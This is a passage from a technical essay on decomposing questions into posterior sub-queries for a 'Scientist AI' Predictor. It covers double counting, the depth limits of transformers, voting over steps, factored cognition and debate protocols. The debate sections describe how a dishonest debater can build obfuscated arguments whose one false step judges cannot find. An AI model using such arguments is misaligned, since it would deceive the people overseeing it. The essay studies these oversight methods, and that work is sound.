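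Each number can carry a label stating that the Predictor computed it and listing the documents in the query. Three sub-answers labelled "includes the inspector's report" would at least show the final model where double counting could occur. However, the model might not use the labels correctly. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) tested how models respond to signs that sources are reliable or independent, and according to Shao and colleagues, it showed that models can recognize such signs without acting on them. A program could use the labels instead, for example by rejecting any set of sub-answers in which a document appears more than once and asking for a query that includes it only once.

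A stricter approach would treat sub-answers the way Bengio and colleagues treat released predictions. They count a released prediction as a value the system set, not as evidence about the past. They also require that no signal flows back through released predictions when these are used to update the Predictor's own answers. Both rules are about predictions that leave the system, so applying them to internal sub-answers is an inference.

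The extension would close the evidence channel, but it would also remove the reason for passing on sub-answers, which is to save computation. Nobody outside the system sees an internal sub-answer, so, unlike a released forecast, it doesn't affect future events. A Predictor that treated it purely as a set value would therefore give the same answer with or without it.

The system could instead enter the sub-answer as a statement about the calculation, such as "the posterior probability of extreme rain is between 0.15 and 0.25". If this statement is true, it already follows from the prior and the data, so it adds no evidence, though it might make the network's computation easier. If it is false, the query is conditioned on something impossible and has no correct answer. The Predictor's slower mode avoids both problems because it conditions on extreme rain coming or not coming, never on its own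 estimates.

Showing the final model only what it needs also helps. *Contextual Drag* tested two ways of cleaning up a wrong solution before a model read it. In one, the model rewrote the solution. In the other, it kept only the steps it considered correct and useful, guided by a plan it had made without seeing the solution. The table shows accuracy on 132 graduate-level science questions.

| Model | No solution supplied | Wrong solution | Rewritten | Filtered |
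|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58.2% | 35.7% | 46.9% | 54.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.0% | 16.9% | 33.3% | 43.7% |
| Nemotron-32B | 66.8% | 49.4% | 48.2% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.6% | 34.2% | 27.0% | 58.4% |

Filtering worked much better than rewriting here, perhaps because a model that rewrites a solution is still following it. The advantage was less consistent on other tasks, and either method at least doubled the computation. Irrelevant material can do harm even when it is correct. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports that such material lowered models' confidence in their answers on most of the measures tested.

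Filtering the inputs can bias the conclusion, for example if only the highest of ten estimates is kept. The system should therefore choose the inputs by their subject before the Predictor returns any numbers.

Developers can test a final model for double counting without knowing the right answer to any question. They give it a set of sub-answers, then the same set with one repeated and labelled as a repeat, and check that its conclusion stays the same.

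The final model could also write a rule for combining the sub-answers before it sees them, using only the list of sub-questions. For example, the rule might multiply the probability of an overflow by the probability that the road floods given an overflow, and classify the plan as inadequate if the result is above 0.02. A program would then fill in the numbers, so nothing the model wrote would depend on them. But a rule written in advance can't adapt to an unexpected sub-answer. If the Predictor gave a 0.6 probability that the sirens would fail, the sensible next step would be to ask why, and the rule doesn't allow for that.

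## Problems in which each answer is needed for the next question

Asking why the dam's sirens might fail makes sense only after the Predictor has given failure a high probability. In other problems, every step depends on earlier answers. For example, to work out a puzzle's position after 40 moves, a system needs the position after 39. Writing all the queries in advance, in a single round, limits how well a system can do on such problems, and better training can't remove that limit.

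### How many steps fit in one call

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer computes many results in parallel, but these can only build on results from earlier layers. A longer input adds work to every layer without adding layers. A model that writes out its reasoning can perform more steps in sequence, because each new token starts another pass through the layers that can use the tokens before it.

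In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much computational power intermediate steps add to a transformer for an input of length n.

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most the problems in L, which need only about log n bits of memory |
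| About n | At least every problem that a finite automaton can solve |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly P, the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |

TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A finite automaton reads its input one symbol at a time and moves among a fixed number of states. Simulating every automaton requires NC¹, a class whose circuits get deeper in proportion to log n, where n is the input length.

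The gap between the first and third rows depends on TC⁰ being smaller than NC¹, which complexity theorists widely expect but have not proved. The upper limits also assume that the network stores numbers to about log n bits. To prove that written steps add power, Merrill and Sabharwal used an idealized form of attention and a slightly modified normalization step. They found no concrete problem in which a logarithmic number of written tokens helped.

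### The limit on one round of queries

Now suppose a proposer writes m queries in a single pass, the Predictor answers each in a single pass, and a combiner adds, multiplies or compares the answers. Let m be at most polynomial in n. The circuits for the m queries sit side by side, so together they are m times as large as one of them but no deeper. Threshold circuits can add or multiply polynomially many numbers in constant depth. The total depth is therefore

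depth of proposer + depth of one query + depth of combiner,

which doesn't grow with n. The whole system is still in TC⁰. If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, there are automata that no system of this kind can simulate on inputs of every length, however its developers train it.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any constant number of passes joined by shallow computations. Covering many queries side by side requires only a small extension of that result. Work on padding, which gives a transformer blank tokens for extra parallel computation, supports the same conclusion. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) shows that a transformer with polynomially many blank tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. According to *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026), this changes little with the type of attention or the width of the model,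 provided the model has enough memory to distinguish positions.

The limit disappears if any part of the system can take more steps as the problem grows. For example, the proposer might write a long reasoning trace before choosing its questions, or the Predictor might use its slower mode with a growing sequence of intermediate statements. The limit also concerns inputs of growing length, so a deep enough network may handle every input of a fixed length.

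He, Fan and colleagues tested the limit by training small transformers on a symbolic version of a puzzle. The task is to work out which of 60 orientations an object ends up in after a list of rotations. Four-layer models that wrote down the result of every rotation solved lists of up to 128 rotations perfectly. When filler replaced those results, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing. Without written steps, two-layer models could follow about 8 rotations, four-layer models about 30, and eight-layer models about 110.

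Writing out steps makes success possible but doesn't guarantee it. On a version of the puzzle written in words, Qwen3-32B with its full trace scored 62% on four rotations and 29% on eight. Without a trace, it scored at most 3%. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, replacing its trace with filler lowered its score by 82 percentage points. These experiments compare traces with no traces, so they don't measure how much of the lost accuracy well-chosen sub-queries could recover.

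He, Fan and colleagues also apply the limit to Jev, a model that returns a probability for every possible answer in a single pass, much as the Predictor does when it answers directly. On long lists of rotations, such a model can do no better than give each orientation a probability of 1/60. This reflects what the network can compute, but it is far from the posterior, which gives one orientation a probability of 1 because the rules and the list determine the answer. The assumption that the Predictor's answers approach the posterior therefore can't hold for direct answers to questions like this.

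Some chains need fewer rounds of queries than they have steps. For example, ten rounds are enough to combine a list of 1,024 rotations. The first round combines neighbouring rotations in pairs, using 512 queries. The second combines those answers in pairs, using 256, and so on until the tenth uses one. This works because the way the rotations are grouped doesn't affect the result, but most arguments and plans have no such shortcut.

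### Replacing 100 million paths with 710 queries

A program can also do the sequential work. Suppose the operators want to forecast the water level behind the dam over eight weeks, and the proposer divides the possible levels into ten bands. Each week's level depends on the previous week's. There are 100 million (10⁸) possible paths through the eight weeks, and a reasoning trace would usually follow one of them.

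The system instead asks for the probability of each band after the first week, which takes 10 queries. For each of the other seven weeks, it asks for the probability of each band supposing each possible band the week before, which takes 10 × 10 = 100 queries. The total is

10 + 7 × 100 = 710.

If Lₜ is the band after week t, the program then computes

P(Lₜ₊₁ = j) = Σ P(Lₜ = i) × P(Lₜ₊₁ = j | Lₜ = i), summed over all ten values of i,

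once for each band in each later week. This takes 700 multiplications and gives the same result as adding up all 100 million paths. The proposer can write every query in advance, and the Predictor can answer them in any order. No query contains a sampled value or an earlier answer.

This is consistent with the depth limit, because the program updates the ten probabilities seven times in a row and would update them more times for a longer forecast. *When does Chain-of-Thought Help* (2026) studies reasoning with the same mathematical structure, a sequence of rules that each move a problem from one of k states to another. For T steps and k values, there are k + (T − 1)k² queries but kᵀ paths.

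The method can also answer questions about the whole period, such as the probability that the dam overflows at some point in the eight weeks. For this question, the proposer can make one of the ten values "the dam has already overflowed". The errors from each week at most add up, so if the Predictor's probabilities for each week are wrong by at most 0.01 for any set of bands, the final probabilities are wrong by at most 0.08.

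However, last week's level has to contain everything from the past that matters for this week's level. If wet weeks tend to follow wet weeks, the level alone isn't enough. The proposer could record both each week's level and whether the week was wet, which doubles the number of values to 20 and raises the number of queries to 20 + 7 × 400 = 2,820. Each further detail multiplies the number of values again.

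### When nobody can list the possibilities

The table of values becomes impossible to build when the intermediate result is a proof step or a plan. Even if an evacuation plan were limited to 50 words from a vocabulary of 1,000, there would be 10¹⁵⁰ possible plans, so the system has to write a plan before it can evaluate whether that plan would work.

The system then needs adaptive questioning, which means choosing later sub-queries based on earlier sub-answers. In the siren example, the earlier answer only decides which question comes next, and the new query doesn't have to include the number 0.6. The dependence is stronger in a proof. Suppose the proposer writes a lemma, an intermediate claim meant to help prove a theorem. The Predictor can estimate in one call whether the lemma follows from the axioms, and in another whether the theorem follows if the lemma is assumed. The second query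 includes the lemma, which the system wrote, but only as an assumption. If the proposer builds its next lemma on the first, a poor first choice can misdirect the whole search.

Many short chains of thought run in parallel can't always replace one long chain. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) describes problems about whether points in a network are connected, in which one long chain has an exponential advantage over a vote among many short ones.

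Once earlier output has to enter later queries, the system's designers can still limit how much of it does.

| What the system carries forward | What a later call can use | How an earlier error can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| The full trace | Everything written so far | Through any sentence in the trace |
| A short summary | Whatever the summary kept | Through the summary, possibly without the text that would expose the error |
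| One checked value | The value and the fixed instructions | Only if the check misses it |

### Summaries and recent text

In theory, a system can discard most of its reasoning without losing any computing power. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) proves that a transformer that regularly replaces its text with a summary can simulate any computer program within a given memory limit. The context the transformer needs depends on how much memory the program uses, including space for its input, and not on how many steps the program takes. For example, counting to a million takes a million steps but only about 20 bits of memory.

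Their result shows that suitable networks exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. As a test, they trained small transformers to imitate a search procedure on Sudoku puzzles. Models that wrote summaries reliably solved very hard puzzles, while models of the same size that kept the full trace failed once the trace grew too long. Larger models could handle longer traces.

The model in *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) reasons in chunks of up to 8,000 tokens and carries recent text, instead of a summary, from one chunk to the next. At the end of each chunk, the software deletes everything except the question, about 100 tokens from the start of the first chunk, and the last 4,000 tokens. The model learns through reinforcement learning to put the information it will need next near the end of each chunk.

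Aghajohari and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters this way, with up to 24,000 tokens of reasoning in total. On competition mathematics, it matched or beat a model trained to keep a full trace of the same length. It also kept improving when allowed up to 128,000 tokens, whereas the other model stopped improving near its training limit. The main gain was in compute. For traces averaging 96,000 tokens, they estimate that training would take 7 months on one H100 processor, compared with 27 months with the full trace.

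Carrying fewer tokens between chunks eventually hurt the model's performance, slightly at 2,000 tokens and clearly at 1,000, though it still did better than before training. Crosswords were a harder test because a solver needs all the words it has already found, and untrained models could lose them at a chunk boundary. Even 4,000 tokens of recent text leave plenty of room for error contagion, since they include the model's latest mistakes as well as its latest results.

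Some systems therefore train the model to summarize. *InftyThink+* (2026) uses reinforcement learning on repeated rounds of reasoning and summarizing, and defines a good summary as short enough for the context limit but informative enough for later reasoning to succeed.

A smaller context doesn't by itself make a system more reliable. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) measured how AI agents' success fell as their tasks got longer. Success fell faster when the context was limited, and the number of steps mattered more than the length of the text.

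Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, found something similar when they had gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a function that turns text into a 128-bit code. The computation takes 196 calls to small tools, and the model had to copy four 32-bit numbers correctly from call to call. The model did much worse when the software removed its private reasoning after each turn, even though the call results stayed in its context. Moving the same reasoning into the model's visible messages didn't help, and those runs usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls.

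In one version, separate stateless calls also did the arithmetic, with a majority vote over three samples. The model that carried the numbers caused most of the remaining failures. Correcting every arithmetic error did not fix a run in which that model had miscopied a number. With exact tools, the model got the right code in 21 of the 34 runs that finished on its better-performing provider. Another 71 runs on that provider never produced a code, and Pai and Xian describe the counts as preliminary. The experiment tested whether a model could store the four numbers without error, which a program could have done.

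### A million steps with one checked state

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, describe MAKER, a system that carries very little information from one step to the next. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

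Each call receives a fixed strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returns the next move and the resulting position, which a program passes to the next call. The 20 disks can be arranged in 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) ways, but the solution visits only about a million of them, so listing every transition in advance would be wasteful.

Before accepting a move, the program samples several answers until one has k more votes than any other. If each answer is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the vote picks the right one with probability

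pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

The table uses this formula to give the chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right.

| Required lead in votes (k) | 1 error in 100 answers | 1 error in 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 98.9% | over 99.9% |

The system required a lead of 3 and used GPT-4.1 mini, a cheap model without special training for reasoning. It made every move correctly. For a task with s steps, the cost grows in proportion to s × ln s, because longer tasks need a slightly larger lead at each step.

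Splitting the task into single moves makes voting practical. If the model gets 1 move in 100 wrong, a 1,000-move answer is fully correct only about once in 23,000 attempts, so the program would need a huge number of samples before the correct answer could win. By the formula of Meyerson and colleagues, giving each call 1,000 moves at that error rate would take over 10,000 times as much computation as giving it one.

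Voting also depends on errors being random. In two runs on 10,000 sampled moves, the model never got the same move wrong in both. Meyerson and colleagues reduced shared errors further by discarding answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since those were often wrong. The Scientist AI's Predictor gives the same direct answer each time, so a program would have to vote over answers to paraphrases or decompositions of the question instead.

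The model received the strategy, so the experiment shows that it could carry out a plan, not that it could find one. Meyerson and colleagues call these abilities execution and insight. They also tried having agents vote on how to split up a problem, and report promising early results on multiplying large numbers. They leave open whether some important problems can't be split into small enough steps.

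### Steps that voting gets wrong

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) reports a puzzle on which the same approach fails. In Checkers Jumping, two blocks of n pieces swap places along a line, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The largest version in the table below needs only 195 moves, but errors were concentrated on a few hard moves, which o4-mini got wrong more than half the time in the larger versions.

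Taking more votes makes a wrong answer more likely when the model makes the same mistake most of the time. If a model is right 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake, requiring a lead of 3 votes selects the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of 10 selects it 2% of the time. Once the program has accepted a wrong position, later calls can't recover the earlier position because they have no record of it.

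LEAD first samples several answers for the next move and accepts the move if they all agree. If they disagree, it samples sequences of eight moves, starting from the current position and from the one before. It discards sequences that conflict with moves it has already made, then chooses the next move by a vote among the rest. Looking ahead can reveal that a move leads to a dead end. The table shows how often o4-mini solved the whole puzzle.

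| Method | n = 11 | n = 12 | n = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move per call | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| One move per call, with voting | 76% | 16% | 0% |
| LEAD | 100% | 56% | 76% |

Within each eight-move sequence, the model again reads its earlier moves, and this sometimes helped. When GPT-5.2 got the first move right, it usually got the later ones right too. Which moves were hard differed greatly between models, so voting among different models might correct errors that voting among one model's answers would confirm.

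Each step of these puzzles has a right answer, so committing to a checked value loses nothing. Voting on an uncertain event, however, distorts its probability. If extreme rain has probability 0.2 and the system samples whether it comes until one answer leads by three votes, the system would continue with extreme rain only 1.5% of the time. It would therefore almost always report that the dam is safe. For uncertain quantities with few possible values, the system should carry all the probabilities forward, as in the 710-query forecast. For plans, it could carry forward several candidates with their probabilities, although any plan the proposer did not generate would still get no weight.

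## Comparison with factored cognition

Researchers were using factored cognition, which splits a problem among isolated workers, years before the Scientist AI papers. They wanted people to be able to supervise AI systems whose work is too complicated to check as a whole, so they kept each worker's task small enough to check. Posterior sub-queries keep calls separate so that an early guess can't influence later answers. The two aims often lead to the same procedure, but they imply different limits on what a worker may see.

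### From HCH to film reviews

In 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagined a person called Hugh who answers questions with help from a machine. The machine perfectly imitates Hugh answering questions with the same kind of help, so Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Pace explains in *Humans Consulting HCH* that HCH is a recursive acronym for the title. If Hugh and every copy each ask five sub-questions, the first four levels contain 780 copies. To answer a question about the dam, Hugh might ask one copy about the weather and another about the gate, then read their answers and reply.

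Iterated amplification tries to approximate such a tree by training. Beth Barnes, a researcher, described the steps on the podcast AXRP (2021). Developers first train a model to imitate a person doing small tasks. The person then works on larger questions by giving parts of them to that model, and a second model learns to imitate the person and the first model working together, which amounts to a tree of depth 2. Each repetition adds a level. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei published a version in 2018, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues summarize as answering questions by decomposition and then training the model to predict the improved answers.

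In amplification, each model is trained on answers that the previous model helped produce, so the system again depends on its own output, this time through its weights. A mistake by one model can become training data for the next. Bengio and colleagues require the Predictor's training to depend only on a fixed dataset and a prior, with no feedback from its own released answers.

Andreas Stuhlmüller founded the non-profit Ought to use machine learning to help people think. Ought's *Factored Cognition* defines its title term as breaking up sophisticated reasoning into "many small and mostly independent tasks", so that people can supervise the steps as well as the result. By the end of 2018, Ought had built two web apps for experiments with people (Ought, 2018). Participants split questions into sub-questions in Mosaic and could divide the work in other ways in Relay.

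In a relay, each person works on a problem for a short time and the next one continues. A participant quoted in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* remembered a problem that needed a fast primality test. One worker could write the test in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. But relay workers build on what earlier workers wrote, so a relay is more like a single reasoning trace split among several people than a set of independent queries.

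Ought's main published experiment came much closer to the design in question, because isolated judges gave probabilities and a fixed rule combined them. Ought (2020) had experts read film reviews by Roger Ebert and write one claim about each review that was clearly true or clearly false. They supported every claim, including the false ones, with subclaims and quotes, and other experts added quotes against it. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step of the argument and gave a probability that it held. A program accepted the claim only if every step's probability passed a threshold.

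The table shows results for about 50 claims, half of them true. Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the program accepted.

| What the judges saw | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| The claim with quotes | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| One step of an argument with subclaims | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

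Calling every claim false would have scored about 0.51, so the arguments did help. But Ought chose the settings for each row after seeing the data, and the results depended heavily on them. Accuracy in the last row falls to 0.55 with the median judgement for each step and a threshold of 75%. The settings that gave 0.69 used nearly the lowest judgement for each step and accepted the step if that judgement was above 23%. Judges disagreed so much about the same step that a cautious rule had to rely on the most sceptical judge.

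### What a worker may see

Many of the mistakes in the film-review experiment came from isolation itself. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The quotes in its favour called the characters "kids" and "brats", which the reviewer meant as insults to people in their twenties. For claims like this, Ought describes a quote q that makes the claim S fairly probable on its own, although the full text t rules it out:

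P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

Both probabilities can be correct, since they are answers to different questions. The experts often couldn't find a short quote that gave the missing context, because the evidence was spread across a review of up to 5,000 characters.

A system of posterior sub-queries could put the whole review in the context. Its calls have to be isolated from the system's earlier answers, but they don't need to be isolated from outside evidence. Factored cognition restricts access to both, because a person has to be able to check each step quickly.

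| | Factored cognition | Posterior sub-queries |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers | A person, or a model that imitates one | A network that estimates posterior probabilities |
| What the worker returns | Usually prose | A probability |
| Who combines the answers | Usually a person or model that reads them | A formula, where one exists |
| What a worker may see | A small part of the problem | Any outside evidence, but none of the system's own answers |
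| What isolation is for | Letting people check each step | Preventing self-conditioning |

What counts as a correct answer depends on who is answering. A model that imitates Hugh is correct if it gives the answer Hugh would give, even if Hugh is wrong. The Predictor is correct if it matches the posterior, which might disagree with everyone whose writing it learned from. Nobody can directly check that match for a question about next season's rain, whereas a supervisor can often tell whether a small piece of human-style reasoning makes sense. Factored cognition therefore relies on people checking the steps for assurance, while the Scientist AI relies on arguments about training.

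Unlike a number, a prose answer can include the reasons for its uncertainty and a warning that the question was badly put. But Hugh, reading his copies' prose, would be as vulnerable as any final model to double-counting evidence and picking up errors from their answers.

Ought's weakest-link rule for combining judgements shows that using numbers isn't enough, because it treats an argument as though it were as reliable as its worst step. Suppose an argument has three subclaims that each have probability 0.7 given their quotes, and the main claim has probability 0.7 if all three are true. Every step passes a 50% threshold, but if the subclaims are independent, the chance that the whole argument holds is 0.7⁴, or about 0.24. Neither calculation accounts for the possibility that the main claim is true for some other reason.

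### Factored decomposition in a language model

Radhakrishnan and colleagues brought factored cognition to language models in 2023 because they wanted faithful reasoning, meaning written steps that reflect how the model actually reached its answer. They compared an ordinary reasoning trace with two ways of splitting up a question:

- In chain-of-thought decomposition, the model writes sub-questions and answers them one after another in a single text.
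- In factored decomposition, it answers each sub-question in a separate call, then reads the collected answers.

The two methods differ mainly in whether the model answers each sub-question in a separate call, so comparing them shows roughly how much separate calls add. All figures in the table are percentages or percentage points, averaged over four sets of questions.

| | Reasoning trace | Decomposition in one text | Separate calls |
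|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Final answers that changed after a mistake in one step | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

For the second row, the researchers inserted a mistake into one step and had the model rewrite the rest. In another test, they cut the reasoning short and measured how much of it the model needed to reach its usual answer. Separate calls scored 20.5 on their index of how much the answer depends on the full reasoning, compared with 10.8 for a trace.

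The third row is the best evidence here for isolation. The user added a remark such as "I think the correct answer is (B)", and the model never mentioned it in its reasoning. Splitting the question within one text didn't protect against this bias, and did worse than worked examples with no reasoning, which lost 16.6 points. Separate calls removed about two-thirds of the loss. Some probably remained because the model still read the original question when choosing the sub-questions and writing the final answer. A different bias, in which every worked example had the answer A, had little effect on any of the three methods.

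The second row is harder to interpret. Radhakrishnan and colleagues count a changed answer as a sign of faithfulness, because it shows that the model used its written steps. But it also means that a wrong sub-answer is more likely to lead to a wrong conclusion. By this measure, DeepSeek R1 would look less faithful because it is better at recovering from errors in its own trace. The second row is therefore not a straightforward gain for a system designed to resist error contagion.

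Separate calls helped most with questions that divide naturally into parts. On HotpotQA, which includes questions like whether two bands have the same number of members, they raised accuracy to 83.0%, from 77.0% with worked examples alone. On elementary science questions, they lowered it from 88.0% to 85.7%. Reasoning traces did better than separate calls on all four datasets.

Some failures came from sub-questions that left out necessary information. For example, to find out whether The Shins formed before Paramore, a model can ask in one call when The Shins formed, but a call that asks when "the other band" formed cannot be answered because it doesn't name the band. The model sometimes wrote sub-questions like this, then repeated them without adding the missing information. In other cases, the sub-answers supported several of the options, and the model chose one without explaining why.

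Decomposition usually didn't improve the answers in Potash's tests of current models, so better models don't necessarily remove the loss of accuracy. Potash combined the parts with a formula and did not test faithfulness, so the results are not a replication. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested only one model, which was not trained for decomposition, and they expected that such training might change the trade-off.

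### How small errors add up

Long arguments are fragile even when every step is quite reliable. If each step holds with probability p given that the earlier ones hold, all n steps hold with probability pⁿ.

| Probability of each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.006 |

A reader who checks 20 steps and finds each one 95% convincing may accept the conclusion, although the argument probably contains a mistake. A formula avoids this error by multiplying the probabilities, but it is more sensitive to the Predictor's own errors. If the right figure for each of 20 steps is 0.95 and the Predictor returns 0.99, the result is 0.82 instead of 0.36. A user would struggle to notice an error of 0.04 in any one answer.

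The research group EleutherAI tested factored cognition on nested arithmetic with early language models and found that mistakes increased with the depth of the problem. The final answer was right only if every step was right. Checking and voting can slow this increase in mistakes, as in the million-move puzzle that Meyerson and colleagues solved, but they only work on errors that a check can catch.

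### Arguments that nobody can fault

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a problem that careful multiplication doesn't solve. People debated physics questions in front of judges who knew less physics. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a false step that neither side could find. The honest debater could say only that each step had a small chance of being wrong, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a long, correct argument. Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments, and as far as they could tell, someone could build one for every physics question they had studied.

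They also give a recipe in formal logic. Suppose F is false, and someone wants to defend it. They choose a statement A that has probability 0.5 and is hard to check, and make two claims:

1. A is true.
2. A implies F.

Together these prove F, so at least one must be false. The second is false if A is true, and the first is false if A is false, since a false statement implies anything. Nobody can tell which one is false without determining whether A is true.

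The dishonest debater can then split each claim again. To defend A, they choose another such statement B and make two claims: that B implies A, and that "B implies A" implies A. If A is true, both claims are true, and if A is false, exactly one of them is false. Each round doubles the number of claims, but only one is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, each with probability 1,023/1,024, or about 0.999, of being true.

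A combiner that multiplied those probabilities would give the argument a 0.37 chance of being sound, although it is certainly unsound. The mistake is the one that put the dam's risk at 0.028, since the claims are not independent. If the first 1,023 are true, the last must be false. With conditional queries, the chain rule gives

1,023/1,024 × 1,022/1,023 × … × 1/2 × 0 = 0.

Barnes and Christiano included the same correction in their debates. A debater who was sure that A and B couldn't both be true, but didn't know which was false, could give A a probability of 0.5 and B a probability of 0 given A. Obfuscated arguments still worked. The honest debater might know from long experience with similar problems that the conclusion is false, but have no way to show this to the judge.

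Bengio and colleagues claim that training penalizes plausible rationales for unsupported conclusions, because their probabilities are inconsistent. In this example, whether that works depends on the queries. If the system asks about each of the 1,024 claims separately, a perfect Predictor returns 0.999 for each claim and 0 for F. These answers are consistent, because they all fit a world in which exactly one claim is false and nobody knows which. A rationale can therefore have steps that all look sound and a false conclusion, without any inconsistency for training to penalize.

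The argument of Bengio and colleagues does hold for conditional queries. A Predictor that missed the pattern and gave each claim a probability of 0.999, conditional on all the earlier ones, would imply a probability of at least 0.37 for F, which contradicts a direct answer of 0. But finding the contradiction requires querying F directly, and the system splits up questions precisely when the direct answer isn't trusted. If the direct answer were 0.4, there would be no contradiction. The last query would also have to condition on 1,023 other statements, and a network may not have learned to answer such an unusual query well.

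The Scientist AI has an advantage over debate here. Debate is meant to help a judge find the truth when the judge can't trust either debater. If developers had good reason to trust the Predictor's direct answers, they could ask whether F is true and ignore the argument. Obfuscation would then matter only when the Predictor needs the argument to find the answer.

Iterated amplification has the problem in a different form. A reply in the comments on Barnes and Christiano's post compares an obfuscated argument to a decomposition containing questions the model can't answer. A tree with such a decomposition and a wrong answer can look the same as one with a good decomposition and a right answer, unless someone expands the whole tree.

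### The prover and the estimator

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people could trust an argument only if it was small enough to search for flaws, or robust enough to hold despite a few. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defined robustness as a precise condition for their prover-estimator debate, in which a prover splits up a claim and an estimator gives probabilities for the parts. A step in an argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong when each subclaim has at most an ε chance, however the subclaims' errors are related.

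| How the conclusion depends on its parts | ρ | Largest chance of a wrong conclusion if ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 subclaims must be true | 20 | 20% |
| All 100 subclaims must be true | 100 | 100% |
| A majority of studies support a drug, and two-thirds of the studies do | 4 | 4% |

The example of the studies comes from Brown-Cohen and colleagues. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong at once to overturn the majority. In the worst case, those failures always happen together, which gives the factor of 4. For the argument with 100 subclaims, the worst case is an obfuscated argument, where exactly one subclaim is false.

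The estimator in this protocol gives a probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims, so it can represent that two subclaims can't both be true. When the prover challenges a subclaim's probability as too high or too low, it earns a reward if the estimator's answers in the next round shift accordingly. In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimator. The available reward grows by a factor of ρ each round, so a successful late challenge makes up for all the prover's earlier losses.

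The main theorem has two parts, for an argument with d levels below the top and q subclaims in each step:

- If an honest prover can answer all the subclaims and its decomposition is ρ-stable, its expected payoff is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on nearly all questions, whatever the estimator does.
- For any prover, there is an estimator that holds the prover's average payoff to at most (the share of questions it answers correctly)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η, where η can be as small as the developers like.

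With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest prover earns at least 1/256. A prover that is right half the time earns at most 1/512 plus η, so the honest prover earns more if η is small enough. The upper bound doesn't require stability, so an unstable argument can make an honest prover lose the debate but can't help a dishonest one on average. Defining stability with conditional probabilities caused an error in an earlier version of the paper, and the July 2026 revision uses marginal probabilities instead.

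The estimator's size grows in proportion to 1/η², and also to q × 2³ᵠ because it has to represent every combination of answers. The exponential factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat q as a small constant. A small q is in tension with stability, since arguments are often robust because they draw on many separate pieces of evidence.

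The proof also shows only that a suitable estimator exists. Constructing it by the proof's method would require the true answers, so developers would have to rely on training to find one. The guarantee is about average payoffs, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular question.

A Predictor that matched the posterior would meet a stricter standard than this estimator, which only has to avoid errors the prover can detect. But the theorem assumes much less about the estimator than the Scientist AI's safety argument assumes about the Predictor. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that their protocol lacks the Bayesian structure of the Scientist AI, and hope that someone can combine the two.

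### Whether hard problems split

Factored cognition and posterior sub-queries both assume that hard problems split into parts that a worker can answer in isolation. Barnes and Christiano describe the factored cognition hypothesis as roughly the claim that a large HCH tree could compute the answer.

In one sense, any problem whose solution a computer can check can be split. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe how to do this by repeatedly halving the record of the check. Twenty rounds of halving reduce a check of about a million steps to single steps that anyone could verify. But a split is useful only if the parts are easier than the whole, and the intermediate parts may not be much easier. A worker who has to say whether the first 500,000 steps are all correct, without going through them, may have a task nearly as hard as the original problem.

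In Ought's experiments with people, arguments averaged 4.2 steps, while HCH could use hundreds or millions of workers, so poor results from small trees are weak evidence about large ones. In these experiments, as in the million-move puzzle, someone who understood the whole problem had already split it up.

In one of the film reviews, the reviewer never called the film good but made their approval clear through a long paragraph about the heroine's bad luck. No single sentence in that paragraph would have convinced a judge. Indirect or ambiguous evidence contributed to 6 of the 12 cases in which Ought's method rejected a true claim. Ought expected larger trees to help, but a larger tree of short quotes might still miss what the paragraph conveys as a whole.

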